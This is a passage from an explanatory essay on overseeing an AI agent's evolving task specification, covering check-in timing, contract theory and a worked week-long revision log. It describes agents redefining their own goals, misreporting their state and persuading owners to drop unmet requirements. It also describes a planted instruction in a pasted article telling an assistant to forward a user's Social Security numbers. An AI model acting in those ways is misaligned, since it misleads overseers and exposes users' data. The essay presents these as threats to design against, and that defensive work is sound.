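The formula treats an hour of the agent's work as equal in value to an hour of the user's. If the agent's hour is worth only a tenth as much, the second term shrinks to a tenth and the best interval grows to about 4.5 hours. It also assumes that the user notices every bad choice at the next check. If each check reveals such a choice with probability *d*, the average delay is *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) instead of *T*/2, and the best interval becomes:

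*T* = √(*c* ÷ (*r*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

With *d* at 50%, that is about 49 minutes. Checking more often won't help, though, if it makes the user less attentive each time.

Two other assumptions fail more seriously. Revisions do not arrive at a steady rate, because people discover the need for most of them when they try something out. A check is therefore more useful when there is a new result to try than after a fixed 1.4 hours. The loss may also exceed the time since the bad choice, because reversing that choice can discard sound work done earlier. No checking interval is short enough for an action that nobody can undo, so the agent has to ask before taking it.

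### Whether to specify more or plan to renegotiate

Check-ins limit the damage from an incomplete specification, but the user could also spend longer on the opening request. Economists have studied the same choice in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it leaves out what the parties should do in some situation that may arise. People can't foresee every situation, and covering all the ones they can foresee is expensive, so the parties often expect to renegotiate.

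Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this theory to AI by treating a reward function as an incomplete contract. They point out that contracts between people work partly because law and custom fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no implied term protecting the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that fills gaps as people do, by drawing on shared norms. In a software project, the standing prohibitions and the conventions of the existing code fill a small share of these gaps.

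*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates the cost of changing highway paving contracts in California after work has begun. Changes disrupt the contractor's work, and both sides spend effort on renegotiation. Contractors who expect this raise their bids to cover it, so the cost can be inferred from the bids. It came to between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid, on top of the cost of the extra work itself. On a $1 million contract, that is $75,000 to $140,000, so $30,000 of additional design work would pay for itself if it prevented half of this cost.

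The highway percentage does not apply to AI agents. Changing an agent's task doesn't cause payment disputes or leave a paving crew idle, as changing a highway contract can, so renegotiation should be easier and planning to revise more attractive. Revising still means discarding work and reviewing the change.

The earlier calculation of whether to ask or act still works for a single detail if the time a question takes is replaced with the time needed to write the detail down. If the user already knows the right answer, a detail that takes five minutes to write and would take 40 extra minutes to change later is worth including when the chance of a revision is above 12.5%.

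Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, reach the related conclusion that buyers should design simple projects thoroughly and pay a fixed price. For complex projects, they recommend leaving the design less complete and reimbursing the contractor's costs, which makes changes easier to agree on. An agent's user might likewise write a full specification for a routine file conversion, but plan for revisions when designing something new.

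### Keeping the wrong people from moving the target

Anyone who can revise a goal can also make it worse, so allowing revisions weakens the protection that a fixed goal offers against agents, intruders and careless users.

An agent might redefine its task to excuse what it has already done. It can't if it is allowed to propose revisions but not to write to the specification file. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found that enforcing an agent's scope outside the model removed the harm from agents exceeding that scope, but not the harm from agents that stayed within it and misreported their own state. The overseer therefore has to check results and logs as well as the agent's reports. An agent can also talk the owner into a revision that makes its work easier, so the record should show who first suggested each change. If most of an agent's suggestions remove requirements it has failed to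 meet, the owner should be suspicious.

Intruders often plant instructions in material that an agent will read. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward the results to a stranger. The assistant should summarise the article and ask whether the user wants the rest done. Treating pasted instructions this way doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the owner's account, because the intruder's messages then carry the owner's authority. Even then, the prohibitions hold, a second person reached through a separate channel must approve wider access, and the scope still expires. The intruder could waste some work by changing ordinary goals, but the owner would find the changes in the record at the next check-in.

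Careless users are harder to stop because they are entitled to make the changes. They may approve a long series of revisions that each look small. For example, ten revisions that each raise the spending limit by 10% multiply it by 2.6. The threshold for fresh approval should therefore apply to the total change since the last full approval. For tasks where even an ordinary goal could do great harm, the organisation can move more of the specification into the fixed part and accept that some legitimate revisions will be delayed.

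Freezing the goal would not stop careless or determined users either. They can rewrite the agent's code by hand or start a new session with a different request, and the record would not show that anything had changed.

### A week-long task from request to acceptance

Suppose a company runs its own version of the drawing program and gives an agent a week to build the diagram menu. On Monday morning, the product owner writes five requirements: (1) the menu creates a shape of the chosen type, (2) a connector joins the new shape to an existing one, (3) the connector reroutes when someone drags either shape, (4) converting a shape keeps its text, style and connectors, and (5) existing drawings open unchanged.

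The agent may never send customers' drawings outside the company's servers or delete a saved drawing. Until Friday at 17:00, it may work only on a test copy of the program and spend up to $200. The owner may revise the requirements, but the head of operations must also approve any access to the live service. The owner expects about one revision every ten hours and values the agent's time at a tenth of their own, so they check in at midday and at the end of each day. The ten checks take six minutes each, or an hour in all.

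| When | Proposed change | Reason | Decision | Version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, morning | The opening specification | Customers take too long to draw diagrams | Approved | 1 |
| Monday, midday | Hand-drawn arrows stay as they are | The agent's list of assumptions had them rerouting | Accepted as a clarification | 2 |
| Tuesday, evening | Withdraw requirement 3 and add a "Reconnect" command (6) | The lines jumped about in the first rough version | Accepted as a reversal | 3 |
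| Wednesday, midday | Upload customers' drawings to an outside website to test the menu on them | Real drawings expose more faults | Refused | 3 |
| Wednesday, midday | Test the menu on 50 invented drawings (7) | Finds many of the same faults without customers' data | Accepted as an addition | 4 |
| Thursday, midday | Offer the menu to 100 customers (8) | The owner wants to know if people will use it | Accepted after a second approval | 5 |

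On Tuesday the owner asks only for connectors to stay where they are. Before changing any code, the agent lists what this affects, including converted shapes, and asks whether a gap between a connector and a moved shape is acceptable. The owner accepts the gap and adds the command for closing it. The agent then replaces the old rerouting test with one that drags an ordinary shape and a converted one.

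A support engineer made the proposal that the owner refuses on Wednesday, in a comment on the project's issue list. The agent finds the comment while reading about an old bug. The comment has no authority, so the agent only records it. The owner likes the aim but refuses because the upload would break a prohibition that even the owner can't lift during the task. The refusal stays in the record, so an agent that finds the comment on Thursday will not treat it as an open request.

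Thursday's revision is a single sentence, but it moves the agent from a test copy to a service that customers use. The agent presents a revised plan that includes backing up the 100 customers' drawings on the company's own servers and adding a way to switch the menu off. The head of operations approves access for those 100 accounts only, until the original deadline.

On Friday the agent runs every check for version 5, and one fails because connectors on converted shapes still reroute. Version 3 removed that behaviour on Tuesday, so the error is the agent's and the specification doesn't change. The agent fixes the fault and runs all the checks again. A reviewer who had only version 1 would now reject the menu because it doesn't reroute connectors. The owner drags a few shapes by hand, the head of operations checks the log for breaches of the two prohibitions, and the owner signs an acceptance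 that names version 5. The agent's access ends at 17:00, and deciding whether to offer the menu to everyone else becomes a new task with its own approval.
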